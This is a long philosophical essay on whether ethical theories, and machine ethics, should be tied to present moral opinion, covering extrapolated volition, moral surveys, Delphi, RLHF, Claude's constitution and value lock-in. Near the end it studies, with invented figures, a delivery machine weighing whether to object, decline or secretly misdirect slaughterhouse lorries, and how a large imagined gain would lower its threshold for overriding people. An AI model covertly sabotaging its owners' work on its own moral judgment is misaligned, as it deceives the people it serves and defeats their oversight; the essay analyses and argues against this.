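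The theory could explain the utilitarians' successes even if utilitarianism were false. Bentham argued that homosexual acts harm nobody, while his opponents relied on scripture and disgust. Almost everyone thinks that harm is relevant, but not everyone accepts scripture, so Bentham's side had the argument advantage and could expect to gain ground whether or not it was right. A utilitarian may be right that people respond to harm because harm is what matters, but the theory's forecast is not evidence for this, since it assumes only that people respond to harm.

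## Should values be extrapolated beyond what people now accept?

Some philosophers ask what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected for longer, rather than forecasting what people will think. If these extrapolated values are the standard for ethics, a theory can be right even if nearly everyone now rejects it. But its defender then has to make a credible case that better reflection would lead people to accept it.

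### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine what everyone involved is going through. He is consistent and dispassionate, has no personal stake, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth in effect perfected the conditions for a considered judgement. Real people meet those conditions only in part, so their views are at best a clue to what the observer would think.

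Ideal-adviser theories are about what is good for a particular person. According to the philosopher Peter Railton, this is what the person "would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about himself and his situation and reasoned without mistakes. An example from crazy88, a pseudonymous co-author of an article on the forum LessWrong, shows why the wording is so roundabout. Someone who wants to go to the cinema should look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of him would already know the time and have no wish to look it up, but would still advise the real man to do so.

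Sobel objected in 1994 that such an adviser may not have one settled view. A woman's fully informed self might recommend the army when she is twenty and a convent when she is sixty. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one may make a person a worse judge of another. The adviser might have to live each life in turn, forget it, and get all her memories back at the end. She might then judge each life quite differently from how she judged it at the time, or she might have gone mad. After living many excellent lives, she might also decide that the real woman's life was so limited that the woman would be better off dead.

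crazy88 and a co-author adapt a proposal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the advisers, versions of a person from various times and possible histories, vote and trade with each other in a parliament. They think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except the one about being better off dead. But somebody still has to decide which versions get a seat. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a parliament chosen at random would be mad.

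Even if it were clear what someone would value after long reflection, that might not bind them now. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He suspects that after years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify giving his partner's interests any special weight. It is not obvious that he should therefore spend the money on strangers.

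A moral realist can say that a person's reflective self is better at detecting moral facts, so its judgements are good evidence about them. An antirealist can only say that the person's own standards favour the process that would produce that self. That works well in simple cases, since someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, would want to be told. But suppose the process includes ten years in a monastery, and the person thinks that monasteries damage people's judgement. Calling the resulting self "ideal" gives him no reason to follow its advice. If there are no independent moral truths, extrapolated values have authority over people only to the extent that they accept the method of extrapolation, which they have to judge by their present values.

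### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a proposal for what a machine far more intelligent than any human should aim at. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him. In a deeper sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this deeper want his volition.

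The proposal extrapolates the volitions of everyone alive today. Arbital's later statement of it, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives them all equal weight and includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. The machine models each person's mind and works out how that person's wishes would change under four conditions.

People would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the killing is not part of his volition. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", because people normally form their views by talking to each other rather than alone.

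The extrapolated wishes will sometimes conflict. Yudkowsky doesn't settle this by simple majority, because a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight and muddled one of 60%. He also wants it to be easier for people's wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves turn out to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't make us fill our lives with cheesecake. It probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (Later in the essay he demotes these rules to features that people might choose, because rules that require compromise could make his first version too hard to replace.)

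The machine should leave people alone on matters where they wouldn't agree at all about what they want. In Arbital's example, it should protect people from another machine that turns people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that protection, but it should let them choose their own pizza toppings, because they would still disagree about those. If it finds no agreement about anything, it should stop, and its designers should reconsider how they defined volition.

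The extrapolation might also produce agreement on something terrible. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of people might be selfish even on reflection, and vote to take away the rights of the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, because he thinks that if he chose ten, he would get at least three wrong. He would allow only an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who approves or rejects the outcome.

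But such a judge gives present moral opinion a veto. Yudkowsky himself imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800, and thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. A Last Judge from 1800 might well have vetoed that future. Arbital suggests basing the veto on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors instead, which would avoid this problem if the extrapolation works. If it doesn't, their extrapolated wishes may contain the same error as everyone else's.

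Yudkowsky says that the result of extrapolating humanity's values would have no moral authority and he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. This answers the objection about why the result should bind anyone, but only by conceding that it doesn't. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* makes the larger claim that people who ask what is right are asking what would result from extrapolating their own way of making decisions. The two positions are compatible because one person's extrapolated values may differ from humanity's.

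### Why not write down the right values?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Designers give a machine a way of finding the values it should serve instead of listing them. His main reason is that any list we wrote would probably contain serious mistakes. Philosophers don't agree on an ethical theory, so most of them must be wrong, and people in the past were confident of moral views that now appal us. A list would also leave things out. The philosopher William Frankena's attempt to list everything that is good in itself has dozens of items, but Arbital says it is certainly incomplete. Tarleton (2010) also prefers a system that discovers which goals we would want on reflection to one with a particular ethical theory built in.

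Bostrom also considers telling the machine to do whatever is morally right and to work out for itself what that is. Its designers would then not have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement to require. And if most people would be selfish even on reflection, this machine, unlike Yudkowsky's, would not have to serve them. But if error theorists are correct, no act is right, and the instruction gives the machine nothing to do. If some acts are right, they might still be terrible for us. On a theory that counts only pleasure, the right act might be to convert all available matter, including our bodies, into whatever feels the most pleasure.

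Bostrom therefore suggests a compromise in which the machine follows people's extrapolated wishes as long as this is morally permissible. The compromise does little to protect us if the pleasure theory is true, because that theory permits only what brings about the best outcome.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed in it. The Greeks accepted slavery, so the machine would have gone on accepting it. Changing its values at random would not have helped, since most such changes would have been foolish. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what instructions Archimedes should have followed, given that nobody could tell him what he was getting wrong. They think we are in the same position and shouldn't try to build a perfected version of our own ethics, because we wouldn't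 have wanted Archimedes to build a perfected version of his.

Yudkowsky has a harsher version, in which cautious al-Qaeda programmers imagine advising an atheist American who is building such a machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless. They need advice that would rescue even him from his deepest errors, and if they find such advice, they should follow it themselves.

The Greek example persuades us because we already think slavery is wrong. Someone who thinks moral opinion changes without improving would say that Archimedes's machine kept one arbitrary moral code from being replaced by other arbitrary ones. The example also doesn't show that extrapolation would have corrected the Greeks, since that depends on why their moral views differed from ours.

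### New facts, progress and drift

Perhaps the Greeks shared our basic principles and differed only about derived norms. Aristotle remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. If the Greeks did share our principles, Archimedes should have told the machine to keep those principles and update the facts, and it would have rejected slavery by the time looms became automatic. Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommend something similar for the future. They point out that if there were persons who could reproduce very rapidly, some of our rules might need to change, possibly including a rule that everyone may have as many children as they like.

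This method can't correct a mistake in people's basic principles. Arbital supposes that the Greeks would have told the machine to aim at glorious deaths in battle. New facts could change their minds if they valued such deaths only because their cities needed defending. But if they valued them for their own sake, better information about warfare might only help the machine cause more of them.

If moral change has been progress, extrapolating from it continues a reliable process and may reach the same conclusions before society does. But extrapolation may fail victims who can't complain, such as the animals and future generations on Williams's list. Forethought adds that designers could create digital minds that never complain about serving us. Anyone who extends the trend to these cases assumes that it will continue without the protests that helped drive it.

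If values have merely drifted, the trend gives us no reason to trust the opinions of 2100 more than those of 1900. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on trends. When a correspondent asked whether he would extend trends among past and present people, he answered that he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual mind. According to Arbital, we also can't just ask what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because by then people might have accidentally altered their brains to feel nothing but bliss. A change of view should count only if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

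Idealising individuals doesn't completely remove the effects of drift, because it starts from values that drift has already shaped. A fully informed and perfectly consistent version of the devout villager of 1300 might still put obedience above liberty.

### Farmed animals

Attitudes to farmed animals show how different the two methods can be. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. According to Forethought, people now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Someone who extrapolates behaviour would therefore predict even more factory farming, and perhaps conclude that people see nothing wrong with it.

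Moral opinion may be moving away from current practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people think factory farming is wrong, and that the share rises by half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would reach 90% in a century. But these people may object only to the worst cages, and some may have changed their minds only because they became rich enough to pay more for eggs.

In idealised reflection, people would first ask what a caged hen feels. If she suffers as much as a dog would, people who already condemn cruelty to dogs might reject the whole industry long before the trend would lead them to. They might go further than the trend ever would and object to killing animals painlessly. If hens turned out to feel nothing, opposition to caging them might disappear, even though it had been rising for decades.

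Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't count the wishes of animals. Arbital argues that including them would lock in a mistake if animals don't matter, and that if animals do matter, people's extrapolated values should reflect that. A minority who care strongly could also be enough to protect animals. Suppose 95 people in 100 slightly prefer to keep factory farms, and the other five care thirty times as much about closing them. If we add up the strength of their wishes, the five win by 150 to 95. Few people would have a strong reason to resist, since a machine this capable could presumably make meat without animals.

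This may be a good prediction, but it makes the animals' protection depend on whether enough people care about them. A proposal from 1800 that counted only the wishes of free people could have left slaves in the same position. The choice of whose wishes to extrapolate relies on present opinion about who counts morally, and common opinion has a particularly poor record on that question. Arbital replies that not everyone would think it fair to include animals, and that "everyone alive" is a simple line that people can agree on in advance. A commenter on the page doubts that people would agree even on that line, since the rich might want votes in proportion to their influence, and parents of large families might want votes for future generations.

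### Would everyone end up in the same place?

All this matters less if reflection leads everyone to the same values. One reason Yudkowsky gives to expect a good deal of agreement is that people often disagree because one side is wrong about the facts or has reasoned badly. He also suggests that love adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. However, hatred cancels out only when groups hate each other about equally, and it would add up if nearly everyone despised the same small minority.

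The order in which people encounter arguments can also matter. Suppose that Mira holds three views which can't all be true, and that we score how firmly she holds each one out of ten:

| Mira's view | Firmness |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong to keep dogs the way factory farms keep pigs | 9 |
| Pigs and dogs do not differ in any way that matters here | 6 |
| It is all right to keep pigs that way | 7 |

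When she notices the conflict, she gives up the view she holds least firmly. If she has already seen a film about how intelligent pigs are, which raises the second score to 8, she gives up the third view and turns against pig farming. If she notices the conflict before she sees the film, she decides that pigs must differ from dogs. She then gets used to this answer, and her confidence in pig farming rises to 9. When she later sees the film, it raises the second score only to 8, so she doesn't change her mind.

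Mira has the same information in either order, and Bayes' rule would give her the same result, because the order in which odds are multiplied doesn't matter. She ends up in different places because she became more confident in pig farming without learning anything in its favour. Ideal reflection could exclude this mistake, but it would not remove the influence of the starting point. Someone who started out approving of pig farming at 9 could see the film first, avoid the mistake, and still keep his view. Yudkowsky's machine would treat such cases as uncertain. It would extrapolate along many paths and act only where they agree.

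Forethought doubts that reflection would lead to full agreement, even after AI has made people rich and given them superintelligent advisers. People today agree about goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Some agreement comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

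Moral opinions may also be similar only because people have reflected so little. Forethought compares people to walkers who have just left the same spot. Two walkers who set off five degrees apart will be less than a metre apart after ten metres but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If there are moral truths that people can detect, reflection might instead bring their opinions closer, just as walkers who start on opposite sides of a valley and walk down meet at the bottom.

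Forethought accepts that agreement is more likely if moral realism is true. But it thinks the true morality would probably seem strange to most people, who might avoid finding out what it is, or believe it and not act on it. Superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily help, because people might ask them only how to get what they already want, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. And if everyone came to agree by consulting the same adviser, their agreement would be no stronger as evidence than that one adviser's opinion.

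Forethought sees little reason to expect people's values to converge if there are no independent moral truths. Correcting mistakes about facts and logic leaves many questions open, including how much weight to give intuitions and how far to let reflection change oneself. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best. Constructivists could reply that some kinds of reasoning are better than others even without such truths, but they would then have to explain why someone who prefers to reason differently is mistaken.

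Forethought, though, asks whether people would converge closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain, and it thinks small differences in values could be enough to lose most of it. A theory that condemns factory farming needs much less agreement. People who disagree about the ideal use of a galaxy might all agree, once they knew what a caged hen feels, that nobody should keep hens in cages. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, and the views of people who know a lot about hens and don't make money from them could help answer it.

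People who never agree could still bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant future by common-sense standards, and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Largely because of arguments like this, William MacAskill now thinks that a future in which humanity survives would achieve, on average, 5% to 10% of its potential value. His earlier estimate was less than 1%. But only those who control resources can bargain this way, so a hen would benefit only if one of them cared about her.

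## Should machine ethics be tied to present moral opinion?

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have machines follow what people would value after long reflection, but nobody knows how to build a machine that could work this out. Engineers who need a moral standard for a machine mostly take it from what people say now. This gives present moral opinion an influence in practice that it may not deserve as evidence about what is right.

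### Learning morality from surveys

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The car could stay on course or swerve, and visitors chose between pictures of the two outcomes. The possible victims differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were crossing the road illegally. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan.

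Visitors also tended to spare executives over homeless people, which suggests that a click is a poor substitute for a considered judgement. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the site gave people no way to say that a car should treat everyone alike. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, most people chose it. The site's visitors were volunteers, and many were young men. Awad and colleagues did not want regulators simply to obey the results, but they thought regulators should know them, because people may refuse to use cars whose choices they find offensive.

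Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle went further in 2021 with Delphi, a language model that gives a moral verdict on almost any action a user types in. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, largely from American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Delphi disapproved of killing a bear, for example, but accepted killing one to save a child. Crowd workers who checked its verdicts on new cases agreed with about 92% of them.

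Some of Delphi's other verdicts were seriously mistaken. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, Delphi's answer was yes, but it changed to no when he raised the number to 101. No moral theory treats those two cases differently. Delphi had apparently learned which descriptions people approve of without learning any principle that connects them.

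Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that averaging crowd workers' judgements describes what the workers think but doesn't establish what is right. The Delphi researchers had taken their method from Rawls's 1951 article, but crowd workers' quick verdicts may not be "considered judgements" in his sense. In the 2025 journal version, the researchers describe Delphi as predicting American participants' judgements, and acknowledge its biases and limited awareness of other cultures. They also try combining it with explicit moral rules, which is closer to reflective equilibrium because a rule can then overturn a verdict.

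### Ratings and written principles

Companies now shape the values of language models mainly in other ways, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then rewards the language model for answers that the second model scores highly. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind point out that such ratings record people's views at one time and don't update when those views change. They also cite findings that this training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people.

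Ratings are not quite moral opinions, though. A rater who prefers a polite refusal to a rude one is judging what makes a good assistant, which may reveal nothing about what she thinks is morally right.

Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a long description of the values and behaviour the company wants its AI model to have. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter*, the company uses it to create synthetic training data. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons in the document instead of listing rules. It expects parts of the document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong" later, and plans to revise it.

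In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic separates unconventional moral thinking from unconventional behaviour. Claude may reach novel and controversial conclusions when it inquires into ethics, but by default it should behave conventionally and respect norms that most people share, such as those against murder and torture. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with these norms, it should treat the conflict as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. It also should not undermine human oversight, even if it is confident that doing so would be right.

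Common opinion is used here to check the machine's reasoning, not to settle what is true, so Anthropic is not committed to the view that most people are right. The document also says that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving", a remark rickmossart highlights in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*.

### Which opinion should a machine follow?

A machine can follow people's moral opinions only if those opinions are fairly stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they would live after a transplant, and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases came up twice in every session. The researchers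 recruited 1,410 people and analysed responses from the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Two answers from the same person differ more often than these figures suggest. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, at random, their answers on any two occasions will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

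An engineer who trains a model on people's moral choices has to decide what to do when those choices change. Suppose Ines and Tom each see the same case ten times, and each picks the patient with children six times. Ines picked the other patient the first four times and the one with children the last six. Tom went back and forth throughout. A model trained on the totals would treat them alike, although Ines seems to have changed her mind and Tom seems undecided. Even Ines's choices are hard to interpret, because she may have realised after some thought that whether a patient has children matters most to her, or she may have got tired and stopped reading the other details.

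Keswani and colleagues found patterns of both kinds. About half of the participants belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 153 kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on these 153 people's choices had a higher error rate than models of the most stable group, by 16 percentage points in one comparison. Their predictions also got worse over time in three of four tests. The researchers conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell why someone changed, so it would be necessary to ask people for their reasons.

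The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over a matter of days. But the same difficulty arises when studying a century of moral change, because a record of what people approved of does not show whether they learned something or their views merely drifted.

Moral opinion also depends on who is being judged. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Different groups judged a repairman at the switch, a repair robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves.

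| Whom people judged | Diverting the train (or programming the robot to) is permissible | They should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Somebody has to program every robot, so the second and third groups judged the same act. Reminding the third group of this lowered approval by about ten points. Chen and Xie suggest that people may hold programmers to a stricter standard because programmers can decide in advance, with time to think. The gap between the engineers and the repairman is less certain. On the question of what they should do, it was about eight points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

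Most people in all four groups favoured diverting the train, so a designer who followed the majority would make the same choice whichever group she consulted. On a more evenly divided question, a ten-point shift could reverse the majority. The designer would then have to decide which question was the right one to ask, and she could not settle that with another survey.

### Why tie a machine to opinion at all?

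People who have to live with a machine's decisions have a claim to some say in them. A company that discovered the true ethical theory would not gain the right to impose it on everyone, just as a judge may not ignore the law whenever she is sure it is mistaken. This argument from legitimacy does not assume that the majority is likely to be right. But present methods give the people affected little say. Nobody elected the raters, and Anthropic wrote its own constitution, with contributions from some outsiders and several Claude models. The argument also does nothing for animals or future generations, who have no say whether or not machine ethics is tied to present opinion.

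Another reason to tie machine ethics to present moral opinion is predictability. People can plan around a machine that follows familiar norms, and can tell when it has broken one. If a machine acted on its latest moral conclusion instead, its owners might not learn of that conclusion until after it had acted.

Public opinion can matter even to someone who gives it no weight as evidence. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* attributes this view to Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine. He thinks even strict utilitarians should consider people's moral intuitions, because offending those intuitions even slightly could delay a technology that saves lives. Suppose self-driving cars would save 10,000 lives a year, and an unpopular rule for emergencies would save another 100. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take a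 century to make up for the lives lost. A utilitarian would then choose the popular rule while still thinking the public is mistaken about ethics.

The remaining argument is that a machine's moral reasoning may be faulty. *Which consequentialism* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) considers machines built to follow an explicit consequentialist theory. Consequentialists disagree about how to compare pleasures with pains, what counts as a preference, and how to add up different people's interests. But they mostly recommend similar actions, so the choice between their theories might seem to matter little for a machine.

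LessWrong's *Moral divergence* summarises Shulman and colleagues' argument that the decent lives of most utilitarians are poor evidence about how a utilitarian machine would behave. They share Haidt's view that people mostly judge by intuition and rationalise afterwards. A machine given only the theory would lack any intuition its designers forgot to specify. A utilitarian surgeon, for instance, would feel the horror of killing that Hare wanted people to keep, so she would spare a healthy visitor even if her calculations favoured killing him. A machine without that horror would depend entirely on estimating the consequences correctly.

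This argument fits today's language models less well, because they learn from human writing and pick up many attitudes that nobody specified. But Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton also warned that a machine which learns values from examples may generalise them wrongly. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter doubts that developers can yet build an AI that would reach the conclusions people would reach after thinking for millennia. Mistakes of this kind do less damage while people can still correct them. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, the same three researchers observe that machine ethics typically assumes machines of limited ability, developed step by step within a human society, which may not always hold.

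### Should machines decide only where ethicists agree?

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) propose that machines should not make any decision on which ethicists have no consensus. They think this still leaves a good deal for machines to do, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

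Their program GenEth looks for a principle behind the cases that ethicists agree on. One example is about when a car should take control from its driver. For each case, ethicists score both options on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. They think the car should take over from a driver who is speeding for no apparent reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. From six such cases, the program infers a principle that gives the agreed answer in each.

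Under one clause of this principle, taking control is preferable whenever it would better keep the car in its lane. Under another, the preferable option is whichever better prevents harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the system could steer him back. Steering him back is preferable under the first clause, and leaving him alone is preferable under the second, so the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases are too few and that more would refine the principle. Still, the example shows that ethicists can agree on every case and end up with a principle that none of them would accept.

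In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues more broadly that existing ways of programming ethical machines lead them to interpret moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably.

The consensus rule is also less neutral than it sounds. In the United States of 1850, writers on ethics disagreed about slavery, so the rule would have stopped a machine from freeing slaves and also from catching runaways. In a society where every respected writer accepted slavery, the rule would have let the machine catch runaways. A machine that people use all day also cannot always abstain. Ethicists disagree about eating meat, but an assistant asked for a dinner recipe has to suggest something, and if it suggests what most people eat, it defaults to present practice.

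### How a machine could entrench present errors

Much present opinion fails Mill's conditions, because people formed it without comparing the alternatives or have a stake in it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that debunking explanations of moral beliefs also raise problems for aligning machines with human values. If natural selection shaped our moral judgements without regard to their truth, a machine that faithfully reproduces those judgements also reproduces the distortion. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which no single moral outlook has complete control.

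People have always taught their errors to their children, but children argue back and eventually replace their parents. The concern about machines is value lock-in, where one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is unlikely. Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this might begin, in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns its user's values and also influences them.

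In the simplest version there is one user. At each step, her values move part of the way towards those that best suit her society's current conditions, and part of the way towards the assistant's picture of her. The assistant, in turn, moves its picture part of the way towards her current values. Because this picture is always slightly out of date, it pulls her back towards what she used to think. If the best values change at a steady speed *v*, she ends up trailing them by a fixed distance:

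lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences her, and *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture. Suppose *v* is 0.002 and *w* is 0.05. Without an assistant's influence, she lags by 0.04. If *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, the lag doubles to 0.08, and raising *α* to 0.4 increases it to 0.20. An assistant that updates quickly adds much less to the lag.

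The researchers also simulated sudden changes in social conditions and found that people took longer to recover when their assistants influenced them strongly. In one run, a strongly influenced population was still badly adapted when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the change. People kept using their assistants throughout because the assistants still matched them. The researchers call this a trust trap because users notice only whether the assistant agrees with them, not whether both are out of date.

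Institutions may also respond to people's values. If they do, users who change slowly also slow the society they are adapting to, which the researchers call double stagnation. If institutions responded to people as quickly as people learn from their surroundings, society would change at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce. With an assistant whose *α* and *λ* are equal, the pace would fall to a third.

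These results are less alarming than the term "lock-in" suggests. In the basic equations, the user trails by a fixed distance but keeps moving, and after a single sudden change she eventually catches up. This delay becomes lock-in only if something else makes it permanent. The model leaves out births and deaths, although much moral change may come from one generation replacing another.

The most important assumption is that society's conditions always determine the right direction of change. People in the model do better the closer their values are to the current optimum, so anything that holds them back counts as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are themselves harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. Under the same equations, if a society were drifting towards cruelty at the same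 speed, the user whose lag had doubled would be twice as far from the cruel values as she would have been without an assistant. Whether the anchor helps or harms depends on whether moral change is progress, and the model cannot be used to test that assumption.

The researchers' proposed remedy has the same difficulty. They suggest that an assistant should weaken its influence and update faster when its user falls out of step with her surroundings. To do this, it would need to know how far she is from the right values, but they admit that in practice it would have to rely on substitutes for that information. If the substitute is how much she differs from her neighbours, the assistant would weaken its influence on both reformers and bigots.

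A related worry is that written principles could make different groups' values more alike. When the researchers added a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, all groups moved closer together, even when people had little influence on each other. A company could reduce the delay by revising its document regularly, but every group would still move towards the same document.

### Believing a theory and acting on it

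A machine's designers could think an ethical theory true and still not want the machine to act on it directly. Whether a machine should act on a theory that conflicts with moral opinion is therefore a separate question from whether the conflict is evidence against the theory. De Luca-Baratta (2019) finds a similar distinction in Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, between a standard of rightness and a decision rule.

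Suppose someone is 80% confident in a theory that condemns killing pigs for food. Most people disagree, but she thinks they would disagree almost as often if the theory were true, so she gives their disagreement a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Her confidence falls only to 78%. Now she has to decide what a machine that manages deliveries for a slaughterhouse should do if it accepts the theory too. It could tell its owners, decline to help, or secretly misdirect the lorries. An option is worth taking only if the chance of being right, times the gain, exceeds the chance of being wrong, times the loss. With invented figures:

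| What the machine does | Gain if the theory is right | Loss if it is wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells its owners | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Declines to help | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Secretly misdirects the lorries | 100 | 1,900 | 95% |

At 78% confidence, the machine should object and decline, but it should not misdirect the lorries. Public disagreement lowered her confidence by only two points, and she would have decided the same without it. The caution comes from the size of the possible loss. Misdirecting the lorries would save few pigs before somebody noticed, and afterwards people could no longer trust machines to do what they appear to be doing. A machine's mistake could also spread further than one person's, because every copy of the same model might make it.

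Common opinion can still be strong evidence of whether a machine has reasoned correctly. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 moral decisions, and common opinion is wrong about 10 of them. The machine gets 8 of those 10 right. Common opinion is right in the other 9,990 cases, but the machine mistakenly rejects it in 1% of them, or about 100. The machine therefore disagrees with common opinion about 108 times and is right in only 8 of those cases, or about 7%. Its designers would have good reason to distrust its unconventional conclusions, even though it is right about 99% of the time overall.

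Whether machine ethics should be tied to present moral opinion depends on how often that opinion is wrong. If common opinion were wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and the machine judged 800 of those 1,000 correctly, about 90% of its disagreements with common opinion would be correct. Williams's list suggests that the error rate varies by subject and is probably highest where the victims can't complain. So a machine's disagreement about the treatment of pigs may deserve more attention than its disagreement about whether to keep a promise.

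One could object that the table assigns a large loss to misdirecting the lorries and only a small gain. If the machine could permanently end a practice as bad as slavery, the gain might be 100,000, and the confidence needed to act would fall to about 2%. But a machine that reasoned this way would override people whenever it could imagine a great enough wrong, and its estimate of that wrong might itself be mistaken. This is a reason to rule out some actions in advance instead of letting the machine calculate each time. Anthropic takes this approach to human oversight, and says it does so because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, not because it thinks being overseeable matters more than being good.

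Such a rule does harm if the machine is right, since the practice the machine condemns continues until people change their minds. The pigs suffer this harm and never agreed to the rule. The rule is easier to justify if people listen to the machine's objections and can change its instructions, and harder if its owners train it to stop objecting.

But even a machine that is only allowed to argue can have a large effect. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model, was given basic facts about its listeners and was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That AI presumably led people towards the truth, but a persuasive machine could also spread a mistaken moral view.

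AI models could also make moral opinion less useful as evidence by influencing it. If one company's models persuade a hundred million people that eating pigs is wrong, those people have not reached that view independently, just as societies that all copied one ancestor have not. The same is true if models trained on the opinions of 2026 persuade people that eating pigs is fine. In either case, a survey in 2040 would partly measure the models' influence, and a theorist who wanted an independent check on her theory would have to find out who had reached their view without the models.
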